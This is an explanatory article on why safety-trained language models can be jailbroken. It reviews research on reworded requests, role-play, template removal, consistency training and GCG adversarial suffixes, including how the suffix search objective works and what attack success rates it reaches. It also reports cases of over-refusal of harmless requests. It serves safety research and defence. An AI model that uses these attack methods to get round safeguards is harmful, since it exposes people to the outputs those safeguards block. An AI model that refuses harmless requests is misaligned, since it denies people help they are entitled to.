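# Jailbreaks that a content-style causal model does not explain: adversarial suffixes, many-shot prompts, prefilled responses and fine-tuning

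## How a language model comes to refuse, and where an attacker can intervene

Developers train language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a burglary. A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that makes a safety-trained model carry out a request it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks reword the request, presenting it as fiction or a technical exercise, or putting it in another language. One theory therefore treats a jailbreak as a change of wording that leaves the content of the request the same. But four well-known attacks do not reword the request. Adversarial suffixes and many-shot prompts add text around it, prefilled responses begin the model's answer, and fine-tuning alters the model itself. Where each attack intervenes depends on how a model produces text and how it comes to refuse.

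### Text, one token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Models divide text differently; Anthropic (2026) told developers that Claude Fable 5 turns the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than Anthropic's models before Claude Opus 4.7 did. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

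Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $\theta$ for the weights, the (often billions of) numbers that training sets and that stay fixed in ordinary use. The probability of a whole response is then a product with one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x; \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}; \theta)$$

Here $y_t$ is the response token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is all the response tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 as the first token, and a full stop a probability of 0.8 after "Paris", then the two-token response "Paris." has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$.

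Early tokens affect all later ones, because the model conditions each token on those before it. The formula does not depend on where $y_{<t}$ came from, so a token that someone else inserted has exactly the same effect on what follows as it would if the model had generated it.

Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. A chat template converts the conversation into that sequence, using special marker tokens to separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. The template for a new reply usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering. Many services also place a system prompt, a block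 of standing instructions, before the first user message.

Refusal depends partly on the prompt template. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested models that had become less safe after training on another model's outputs, giving them harmful requests while removing the template piece by piece. The format could substantially change how much safety was lost, but no single piece of the template accounted for the whole loss.

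### Training a model to refuse

After pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus, the model does not refuse much. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave two open models 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The pretrained version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and the chat version never did. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%.

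A language model usually learns to refuse through two kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair example prompts with good responses and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. For a harmful prompt, the good response is a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and training raises the probability of those that score well.

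Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did both for GPT-5. For the supervised stage they gave a reasoning model each prompt together with the relevant safety policy, and recorded its reasoning and its answer. A second model filtered out unsafe answers. They then trained on the prompts with the policy taken away, so that the model would learn to reason from the policy without having it in front of it. In the reinforcement stage each response $i$ earned the reward

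$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

where $h_i$ is its helpfulness and $s_i$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. Detailed instructions for a serious crime have $s_i = 0$ and earn nothing, however helpful they are. A refusal that explains itself and suggests a legitimate alternative might have $s_i = 1$ and $h_i = 0.6$, and earn 0.6.

OpenAI's older method trained the model to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, and this proved brittle. Yuan and colleagues report that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, supplied technical figures for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same figures. In a controlled comparison, the newer training gave safer answers to such ambiguous requests and did about as well as the older training on openly malicious ones.

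Refusals tend to start the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the 330 harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases. Qi and colleagues think that the training methods encourage a model to rely on such openings. Human-written training examples rarely show the assistant starting to comply and then backing out. And once a model reliably opens with a refusal, reinforcement learning almost never samples a response that opens otherwise, so it can rarely penalize what would come next. On this account, safety training mostly changes the first few factors of the product above.

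Commercial services add other defences to trained refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that watch for misuse and later detection of abusers. Trained refusals can still improve a lot. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that safety instructions in the system prompt helped.

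### Where an attacker can reach

An attacker who wants a different response has three things to work on in the formula: the prompt $x$, the earlier response tokens $y_{<t}$ and the weights $\theta$. (Asking again and again is another route, since an improbable answer turns up eventually, but it changes none of the three.)

The familiar kind of jailbreak rewords the request, but two of the four attacks leave it unchanged and add text elsewhere in the prompt. An adversarial suffix is a string, often unreadable, that the attacker places after the request. An optimization procedure finds it, typically by searching for a string that makes the model more likely to begin its response by agreeing. Many-shot jailbreaking places many examples of an assistant answering harmful questions before the real request. It exploits in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its prompt without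 any change to its weights. Prompts can now hold many examples, as Claude Fable 5 accepts a million tokens.

In prefilling, the attacker sets the start of $y_{<t}$ by writing the first words of the response, and the model continues from there. The technique also has innocent uses, such as keeping an answer in a set data format, and Hugging Face documents it as an ordinary feature. Anthropic's interface returns an error if a developer tries to prefill a response from Claude Fable 5, but people who run an open model on their own machines can still prefill because they control the whole token sequence.

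A fine-tuning attack changes $\theta$ through further training that weakens the model's refusals. Further training can also weaken them unintentionally. Qi and colleagues point to earlier findings that this can happen even when the training data is harmless.

Researchers have looked for common causes of jailbreaks since at least 2023, when *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt) attributed them to conflicts among training objectives and to safety training that doesn't cover all of the model's abilities. Researchers mostly compare attacks by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer.

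I would not read much into a gap between two papers' success rates unless their set-ups match, because the test conditions can matter more than the choice of attack. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists results on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. One method that edits the weights succeeded on 22.6% of requests to Llama-2 7B with the model's default system prompt, and on 79.9% without it. The open model Qwen 7B answered 7.0% of the requests with no attack.

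### Looking inside the model

Success rates show whether an attack works. To find out how, researchers look at the numbers that the model computes on the way to its next token. A hidden state is the vector of numbers at one token position and one layer, a layer being one of the steps through which the model passes its input. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, each hidden state holds 2,048 numbers. Writing $h_i$ for the hidden state at position $i$, and leaving out some details, a layer does this:

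$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i + \mathrm{Attn}(h_1, \dots, h_i), \qquad h_i^{\text{new}} = \tilde{h}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{h}_i)$$

Attn is attention, which combines information from position $i$ and the positions before it, with weights that depend on the text. In "Anna lost her keys", the computation at "her" can use "Anna" but not "keys". MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Because the end of the template comes after the entire request, the hidden states there, just before the response starts, can include information from all of the request and from anything an attacker has added to it.

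A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states. For example, one could collect hidden states from a hundred harmful and a hundred harmless requests and fit a vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive only for the harmful ones. If the probe also works on new requests, the hidden states carry information about harmfulness. OpenAI's safeguards include "activation classifiers" against cyber abuse, which use much the same idea.

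The vector $w$ picks out a direction in the space of hidden states, and there are other ways to get one. Arditi and colleagues averaged the hidden states for harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones and subtracted:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They found such a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models refused far fewer harmful requests when they removed the component along this direction from the hidden states, and refused harmless requests when they added the direction. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

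The "refusal direction" is named for what it does. Arditi and colleagues concede that it might represent harm or danger, or nothing that can be neatly described. The direction found can also depend on the method used to find it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies a different behavior, the "I don't know" kind of refusal, in Qwen3-1.7B. Subtracting averages gave a direction that also reflected the question's topic, while the probe's direction mainly tracked the hedging words that open a refusal.

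Refusal seems to involve more than one direction, as the title of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests. According to a survey of this work in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction, and found that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the hidden states still mark the request as harmful. If that holds widely, a jailbreak can succeed without disguising a harmful request.

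### Observing and intervening

Reading a hidden state with a probe and changing it are different kinds of experiment. The difference is easiest to see in a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The philosopher James Woodward (2007) uses the example of a barometer. Air pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the chance of a storm:

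reading ← air pressure → storm

A drop in a barometer's reading is a reason to expect a storm, unless someone has pushed the needle down by hand. Forcing a quantity to a value is called an intervention and is written do(). P(storm | reading = low) is high, but P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm), because the hand has replaced air pressure as the cause of the reading. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) shows how to use causal diagrams to work out when non-experimental data are enough to identify a causal effect. A causal model has to predict the effects of interventions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains, so it can be tested.

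A probe's output is like the barometer reading. It can track harmfulness even if the model's refusals depend on something else. Adding or removing a direction is an intervention, so the yoga refusal is better evidence about causes than any probe's accuracy. This evidence is not conclusive, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which uses the same two operations, explicitly does not claim that they establish what causes refusal.

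One can intervene on prompts in the same way. OpenAI's pair of pyrotechnics requests asked for the same information in different words, and o3's response flipped. This comes close to an intervention on wording alone, though the blunter version also hinted more strongly at a harmful purpose. A theory that safety training ties refusal to wording predicts such flips. It is less clear whether the theory can explain attacks that leave the wording of the request unchanged. One might try to count a suffix's extra characters as part of the wording, since the model receives a different text, but after a fine-tuning attack the prompt can be exactly the same as before.

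## The content-style model and the reworded requests it explains

Testing whether refusal depends on wording requires a version of that theory that makes predictions, and a causal graph from research on images provides one. Neural networks that recognize objects can mislabel a photograph after a change too faint for a person to notice. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) proposed the graph to explain these errors, and the content-style model of jailbreaks applies the same division between content and style to text.

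### The graph for images

The core of the graph has four nodes:

S → X ← C → Y

Zhang and colleagues sort everything that shaped an image, X, into two groups. Content, C, is whatever matters for the correct label, Y, such as the animal in the photograph. Style, S, is everything else, such as texture or lighting. Only content has an arrow to Y, and content and style are independent, so you can't infer anything about the animal from the lighting.

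That independence holds across all images taken together. But a classifier works on a particular image, X, which is an effect of both S and C, and knowing an effect makes its causes informative about each other. Suppose, with requests in place of images, that half of all requests are harmful and half contain alarming words, with no connection between the two, and that a crude filter flags any request with either property. The filter flags every request with alarming words, and half of those are harmful. It flags a request without alarming words only if the request is harmful, so all the flagged requests of that kind are harmful. Vocabulary therefore carries information about harm among the flagged requests, though it carries none overall.

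Style helps identify harmful requests only when the input leaves the content in doubt. If a careful reader could tell from the text whether a request is harmful, its alarming words would add nothing. A network that picks up on only some features of the text can't judge the content as well as that reader, so style can help it guess.

Zhang and colleagues write the classifier's task as a sum over possible styles $s$:

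$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_s P(s \mid X)\, P(Y \mid X, s)$$

A network that learns the second factor, the association between label and style, can score well on new images from the same source as its training images. Its accuracy depends on that association staying the same. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out that a statistical model's predictions hold only under the conditions that produced its data. They note that vision systems can fail badly on a familiar object in a setting where the training images rarely showed it.

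The full graph has another node, which matters a good deal for jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues represent the attacker's change to the image by a separate variable E, with arrows into it from X, Y and the network's weights θ. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the network's error as large as possible:

$$E_{adv} = \arg\max_{E' \in \mathbb{B}} \; \ell\big(h(X + E'; \theta),\, Y\big)$$

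Here $h$ is the network, $\ell$ measures its error and $\mathbb{B}$ is the set of perturbations small enough to be allowed. Setting E to zero gives back the ordinary image. Removing the arrow from θ gives an attack made without seeing inside the network, and removing the arrow from X gives one that uses the same perturbation for every image.

Zhang and colleagues restrict their analysis to imperceptible perturbations, which barely alter style in the ordinary sense. In their causal graph, the attacker does not change S but uses E to exploit the association the network has learned between style and label. A model of jailbreaks that keeps only C, S, X and Y therefore omits E, the variable that represents optimized attacks.

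### The version for prompts

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, apply the division to the safety training of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They split a prompt into two parts:

$$X = (C, S), \qquad S = S_{\text{fmt}} \cup S_{\text{lex}}$$

$C$ is the intent of the request, harmful or benign. $S_{\text{fmt}}$ is formatting, mainly the marker tokens of the chat template. $S_{\text{lex}}$ is sensitive vocabulary, words like "exploit" and "vulnerability" that are common in safety datasets but also appear in ordinary questions from people who maintain computers. Neither kind of style determines whether a request is harmful.

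Liu and colleagues do not assume, as the image graph does, that style is independent of content. They say the model learns style as a cue for refusal because the two correlate strongly in the training data. In *CausalAdv* an association appears even in perfectly balanced data, while here it comes from how people collected the examples, so different data could remove it. In both cases, the trained model can be expected to make errors when style and content no longer go together as they did in training.

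Liu and colleagues attribute training's reliance on the cue, and its neglect of intent, to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features first, and to a resulting effect called gradient starvation. When a simple cue already predicts refusal well, the training error is close to zero, and little signal remains for learning anything harder. They looked for this pattern in one reinforcement learning run. In the first 40 steps, the reward rose sharply and the model came to depend more on the template. From step 40 to step 100, that dependence shrank, but the model refused more and more harmless requests. After step 100, the reward was near its maximum and the updates became smaller. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't rule out others.

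The following scoring rule is an illustration, and no real model works this simply. Let $c$ be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Let $s$ be 1 if the wording resembles the harmful requests in the safety training data and 0 if it doesn't. The model refuses when

$$c + 3s - 2 > 0$$

| Request | c | s | Score | What the model does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, familiar wording | 1 | 1 | +2 | Refuses, correctly |
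| The same request, reworded | 1 | 0 | −1 | Complies: a jailbreak |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 0 | 1 | +1 | Refuses: over-refusal |
| Harmless, ordinary wording | 0 | 0 | −2 | Complies, correctly |

If the training data contains only requests like those in the top and bottom rows, this rule makes no errors on it. The better rule, $2c - 1 > 0$, ignores style and also makes no errors, so the data gives no reason to prefer it. The two errors in the middle rows, a jailbreak and an over-refusal, both come from the coefficient 3. Changing the constant can't correct both, because any constant high enough to make the model refuse the reworded request also makes it refuse the harmless one.

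### What an attack has to be like

For the model to explain a jailbreak, the jailbreak has to fit the graph. That gives four requirements, which are this reference's own test and appear in neither paper:

1. The attack changes the text of the request.
2. It preserves the content and adds no other information relevant to the right response.
3. The attacker chooses the style independently of the content and of the model's weights.
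4. The model stays fixed.

The first follows because an attacker who uses style can affect the response only through X. If the request reads exactly as before, its style hasn't changed. The second follows from the arrow C → Y. Asking for something different, or supplying a fact that bears on whether to help, changes the right response, so a different answer need not be a failure. The third follows because the graph has no arrows into S from C or θ. The fourth holds because the model explains failures of one fixed rule. In the scoring example, the attacker changes $s$ but not the 3.

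Applying these requirements takes some judgment. If prefixes and suffixes count as style, as they do for Zhou and colleagues (2026), the first requirement excludes very little. The third requirement, independence, is a matter of degree. Translating every request into Welsh takes no knowledge of the model, but an attacker who tries twenty paraphrases and keeps the one that works has learned something about the weights, if only through the model's responses. Many successful rewordings therefore meet this requirement only roughly.

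The content-style model makes two testable predictions. The first is that restoring the wording restores refusal, since setting $s$ back to 1 brings the score back to +2. A good test is to restate the meaning of the reworded request in plain words and see whether the language model refuses. Deleting whatever the attacker added would be a poor test, because undoing an attack should work under any theory. The second prediction is that training for invariance, which means giving the same response to every wording of the same request, removes the weakness. This training amounts to pushing the coefficient on $s$ to zero. If that happens, over-refusal should fall along with jailbreaks.

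### Putting requests back into plain English

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the first test. They define a structural link as a one-to-one pairing of inputs that have the same meaning and are equally harmful, such as an English instruction and its Welsh translation. A system is safe with respect to a link if a safe response to one member of a pair guarantees a safe response to the other. They exclude jailbreaks that set the model's objectives against each other because these can greatly change a prompt's meaning. This restriction is much the same as the requirement to preserve content.

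Broomfield and colleagues then built matched attacks, with the same text in one message or spread over several, and the same instruction as plain text, one image of text or several images. Average success rates were close for one message and for several, at 21.0% and 24.1%, but the form often decided whether a particular attack worked. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when spread over several messages and 8.3% only in a single one. Images made a bigger difference. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 3% of the instructions as plain text and 72% as a single plain image. GPT-4o went from 10% for text to 50% for a cipher spread across several images. They counted an attack as successful if any of its runs scored above zero for harmful engagement, a generous standard, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

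Their defence first asks a model to rewrite the input as a plain English instruction that captures its core intent. If the model refuses the plain version, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, the model receives the original input. With GPT-4o in both roles, and the two kinds of image attack that had worked best against it, attack success fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used safety filter from Nvidia, reduced attack success to 7% but refused 42% of the harmless inputs.

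This is good evidence for the content-style model, since the rewriting step used only the disguised input and the language model still went back to refusing. Two features of the design make the evidence look a little stronger than it is. The language model gets two chances to refuse, though if that fully explained the result, false refusals should have risen by more than four points. Also, a language model asked for the "core intent" may state the harm more bluntly than the attacker's instruction did.

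The experiments also show that two inputs can have the same meaning to a bilingual person even when the model can't understand one of them. The models properly understood only 2.83% of the image instructions in Welsh or Tamil, compared with 44.82% of the text instructions in those languages. Attacks using such images rarely succeeded, but little of this was because the models recognized and refused them.

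### Missing templates and added formats

Liu and colleagues tested whether models' safety depends on formatting by removing the chat template and leaving the user's instruction unchanged. They gave models malicious prompts from three collections and used a classifier, Llama Guard, to measure the share of safe responses. One of the models was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Before any further safety training, removing the template lowered its share of safe responses by 1.2 percentage points on average. After supervised fine-tuning on safety examples, the fall was 12.8 points. The fall was largest on prompts already reworded by automated attacks, where the share of safe responses dropped from 99.0% to 77.7%.

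Safety training made this model safer but also more dependent on the template. A related 14-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. Qwen3-4B's gap changed little, from 13.8 points before the extra training to 15.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 13.5 after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B had probably become dependent on the template earlier, during its developer's own training, but the experiment can't establish that. Removing the template might also simply disrupt a model trained with one, though the 7-billion-parameter model's tiny initial gap suggests that disruption isn't the full explanation for that model.

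The repairs tell us more about the theory. Liu and colleagues used two. One trains the model to give the same safe response when its attention cannot reach the template tokens. The other adds harmless questions built around the words that most affect refusal, which they find by masking words in harmful requests one at a time. For the 7-billion-parameter model the results were:

| Training | Fall in safe responses without the template (points) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
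| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.8 | 48.7 |
| with template consistency only | 4.8 | 48.0 |
| with harmless contrast questions only | 14.4 | 28.0 |
| with both | 3.6 | 33.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.5 | 74.3 |
| with template consistency only | 2.6 | 70.0 |
| with harmless contrast questions only | 12.9 | 28.7 |
| with both | 3.6 | 31.0 |

Each fix mainly helps with the problem it targets. Template consistency barely changes over-refusal, and the contrast questions do not narrow the template gap and sometimes widen it. Under reinforcement learning they doubled it, which would make sense if a model that can no longer rely on vocabulary relies more on format. The scoring example therefore oversimplifies by using a single $s$. Real models have several style cues, each with its own coefficient, and a jailbreak and a false refusal may come from different cues.

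The two repairs together also helped against attacks that Liu and colleagues had not trained on. One was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target model complies. On a test set of 100 requests, the fine-tuned model withstood 70% of PAIR attacks with standard training and 86% with the repairs. The model trained by reinforcement learning already withstood 96% without the repairs. Its largest gain was against a version of the optimized-suffix attack adapted to reasoning models, where the share it withstood rose from 84% to 95%.

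Style can also help an attacker by making a harmful request resemble harmless ones. People often ask chat assistants for lists, and in *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking for a list makes a harmful request more likely to succeed. They took 2,134 requests from seven collections of harmful requests and had GPT-4o cut each one down to its core intent, using only words already in the request. A second model checked that each shortened request kept its meaning. They then gave both versions to 36 models, and the full requests succeeded more often than the shortened ones on 32 of them.

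The models that attended more to the style words than to the harmful ones tended to show a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.456. Xiao and colleagues also looked at OLMo, a family of models whose instruction-tuning data is public. The style phrases in successful requests shared more two-word sequences with that data than those in failed requests. One would expect this if the models had learned to associate common phrasings with harmless requests.

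It is doubtful, however, that stripping a request preserves its content. In one of their examples, a question about how to write a deceptive email becomes a bare phrase naming the act. In another, a medical request loses the detail that the patients have no diagnosis. A model that receives a fragment may fail to give a harmful answer simply because nobody has asked it for anything. Xiao and colleagues ran a more controlled check, adding six set styles to 50 core intents, and all six raised the success rate. But they still compared the styled requests with bare phrases, and some of the styles change what the user wants, such as a poem about a crime instead of instructions for it.

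Their second experiment avoids most of this trouble because it compares styles with one another. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on different versions of 1,000 harmless instructions, phrased as requests for lists, as requests for poems, in mixed styles, or with no added style. Then they tested each model on harmful requests in every style. Refusal weakened in every case, as earlier work on harmless fine-tuning would suggest, but most when the test style matched the training style. Whether the style phrase came before or after the instruction made little difference. Replacing part of the training data with style-free instructions greatly reduced the effect.

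This fine-tuning changes the weights, so it would not meet the requirement that the model stay fixed if it were used as an attack. It is still the best evidence in the group about where a dependence on style comes from, since Xiao and colleagues manipulated the training style directly. The results of their remedy are also consistent with a dependence learned from the training style. After training on 10,000 poem requests, the model's attack success rate on harmful poem requests rose by 39.4 points. It rose by 16.6 points when safety examples in assorted styles were mixed in, and fell by 1.5 points with 50 safety examples phrased as poem requests. The general weakening in styles that the model had not trained on needs another explanation.

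### Training a model to ignore the wording

Consistency training tests the prediction about invariance. It starts from pairs of prompts, a plain harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version of the same request that it answers. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used two forms. In the first, the model writes a response $y$ to the plain prompt, and fine-tuning makes that same response more probable after the jailbreak version $\tilde{x}$, by minimizing

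$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability. The second form ignores responses. It trains the hidden states for the jailbreak version to match those for the plain one, at the tokens that the two prompts share at the end.

Irpan and colleagues built between 830 and 1,330 such pairs for each model. Training on responses cut the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test set. The average success rate over two test sets was 5.7% after training on responses and 38.1% after training on hidden states. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the user, training on responses made the answers to the two prompts more similar but the hidden states less similar. A model can evidently learn to respond the same way to two wordings without representing them the same way internally.

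This result seems to fit the prediction, but the rise in over-refusal does not. After the response training, Gemini answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 88.3% after the hidden-state training. Irpan and colleagues call this drawback of the response training substantial. Pushing the coefficient on $s$ to zero would have reduced both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Instead, compliance fell and over-refusal rose, which looks more like a change to the constant that makes the model more likely to refuse in general. That isn't surprising, because every example in this training data ended in a refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless examples to fix the problem, and Liu and colleagues' contrast questions suggest that they are right.

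Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed the method so that the model learns from its own current responses. The model answers the jailbreak prompt $\tilde{x}$. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each token of that answer as if it had followed the plain prompt $x$, and training reduces the difference

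$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the frozen copy. Suppose that the model gives an agreeable first word a probability of 0.5 after the jailbreak, and that the copy gives it 0.005 after the plain request. Then $\delta_t$ is $\log 100$, about 4.6, and training pushes that word down hard. For a word about equally likely in both cases, $\delta_t$ is near zero.

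Han and colleagues trained three models of up to about 20 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. Attack success rates fell from 32%, 38% and 36% to 0%, 0% and 1%. The older response training did about as well on these fixed attacks, but it reduced the accuracy of one model, gpt-oss-20b, to single digits on general tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. The new method preserved much more of that accuracy.

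They also trained an attacker against each defended model, rewarding it for every harmful answer it extracted. It succeeded on about 97% of requests to the undefended models and close to none after the new training. This attacker adapts its wording to the target model's behaviour, so its choice of style does depend on that model's weights. The defence still held up, which suggests that invariance can cover more than the rewordings in the training set. However, the attacker had only 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better.

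I think this success is weaker evidence about the cause of jailbreaks than it appears from the numbers. The jailbreaks that Irpan and colleagues used include role-play, added prefixes and suffixes, and harmful requests hidden in long lists of harmless ones, so the training teaches a model to ignore many things besides wording. A model trained on hundreds of jailbreaks paired with refusals might resist new ones regardless of why the old ones worked. Irpan and colleagues also tried two alternatives, fine-tuning on refusals from an older model and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and both also cut attack success considerably.

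The method also depends on the model behaving well on the plain prompt. If a model answers a plainly worded harmful request, consistency training teaches it to answer every rewording. Irpan and colleagues filtered their data to avoid this. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that such training can worsen existing misalignment.

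### Is role-play only style?

Both consistency studies treat the role-play around a request as irrelevant. Han and colleagues say that the harmful intent is unchanged and only the surface differs. If so, role-play should be a clear example of the content-style model, and a natural guess is that the fiction hides the harm.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, examined the internals of four open models. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic and form, and put both into the same four role-play prompts. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests without role-play, depending on the model and the collection of requests, and between 0% and 10.4% with it.

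To measure recognition of harm, they computed the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, as Arditi and colleagues did to find refusal directions, once with role-play and once without. The score is how much of the difference without role-play remains, along the same direction, when role-play is added, so 1 means it is as strong as before and 0 means it is gone. They measured this over the words of the request and over the template tokens just before the response. Where role-play had overturned a refusal, the later layers kept most of the distinction between harmful and harmless over the request (0.75 to 0.80) but little of it over the template tokens (0.09 to 0.14). Where the model still refused, the score over the template tokens was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30.

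Part of that contrast arises because each role-play prompt ends with instructions that come after the request, and these can't affect the models' hidden states at the request. In most of the comparisons, the plain prompts also had a system message that the role-play prompts lacked. Gemma's template doesn't allow system messages, so its comparison didn't have this difference, but it showed the same pattern, with 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the response.

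Interventions strengthen the case. When Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference back at the start of the response, refusal returned, in some settings for every request. They derived the correction from the same requests they tested it on, so the 100% figure is too optimistic. Later interventions, which they tested on held-out requests, also restored some refusals, but they were imprecise. One raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

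In the scoring example, wording raises or lowers the score, but the harmful version of a request always scores exactly 1 more than the harmless version in the same wording (2 against 1 when the wording is familiar, −1 against −2 when it isn't). In the role-play study, the gap between harmful and harmless requests nearly vanishes where the answer begins, as if the role-play had shrunk the coefficient on $c$. The graph in *CausalAdv* permits this because it doesn't specify how content and style combine. But a defence that only helps the model recognise harmful content in unfamiliar wording would miss this kind of jailbreak.

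Role-play also does not fit the requirements well. The attacker keeps the wording of the harmful request and adds text around it. Some of that text specifies what to produce and how, and a user who asks for a film scene is asking for something other than a set of directions, even if a careless answer would serve as both. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the parts depend on one another. Adding the scenario to prompts that already had the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points on average, while adding the closing instructions to prompts that already had the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding a persona to both raised it by another 12.4.

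One of their experiments comes close to testing whether the models respond to the framing's meaning or its wording. In Llama-3.1-8B, they had found three attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, with a large influence on the scenario's effect. When they copied these heads' outputs from prompts that told the model to carry out an activity into prompts that told it to analyse one, harmful compliance fell by 43.8 to 59.4 points. This drop is consistent with sensitivity to meaning, but the experiment could not separate meaning from wording, because copying between two differently worded instructions to analyse also changed compliance.

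## Optimized adversarial suffixes

A model may respond to a role-play prompt's meaning or to its wording, but most adversarial suffixes have no meaning. They are strings of word fragments and punctuation produced by a search program. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made the attack reliable with a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). One GCG suffix made Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with 84 of 100 harmful requests that the search had not used.

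### What the search optimizes

GCG does not search for a particular harmful answer. A request usually has many possible answers, and Zou and colleagues wanted one suffix to work on many requests, so they chose the start of the response as their target. Write $q$ for the request, $a$ for the suffix and $y^*$ for an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request. The search tries to make this quantity small:

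$$L(a) = -\log p(y^* \mid q, a; \theta)$$

If the model gives the agreeable opening a probability of 0.0001 without a suffix, $L$ is about 9.2. A suffix that raises the probability to 0.5 lowers $L$ to about 0.7. Once a response begins with this opening, the harmful answer tends to follow. The opening has to restate the request because otherwise a suffix could produce an agreeable first word by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

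An attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount, as they could a pixel. GCG therefore uses the gradient, computed from the model's weights, to estimate how much each replacement token would change $L$ and to choose which replacements to test. $L$ doesn't reward grammar or sense, and very few strings of tokens are readable, so a search that keeps whatever lowers $L$ will usually end on an unreadable string.

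Some suffixes are partly readable. One contained a phrase that amounted to an instruction to begin by agreeing, and Zou and colleagues had the impression that such phrases were more common when they optimized on several requests and several models at once. A suffix might therefore be just a garbled instruction. However, when Zou and colleagues asked models in plain words to start with the agreeable phrase, this had much less effect than the unreadable suffixes, even though both aimed at the same opening. With the plain instruction, GPT-3.5 complied with 5.7% of 388 harmful requests and GPT-4 with 13.1%, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% without any attack. A single suffix, optimized on other models, succeeded on 47.4% and 29.1%, and trying several suffixes raised this to 86.6% and 46.9%.

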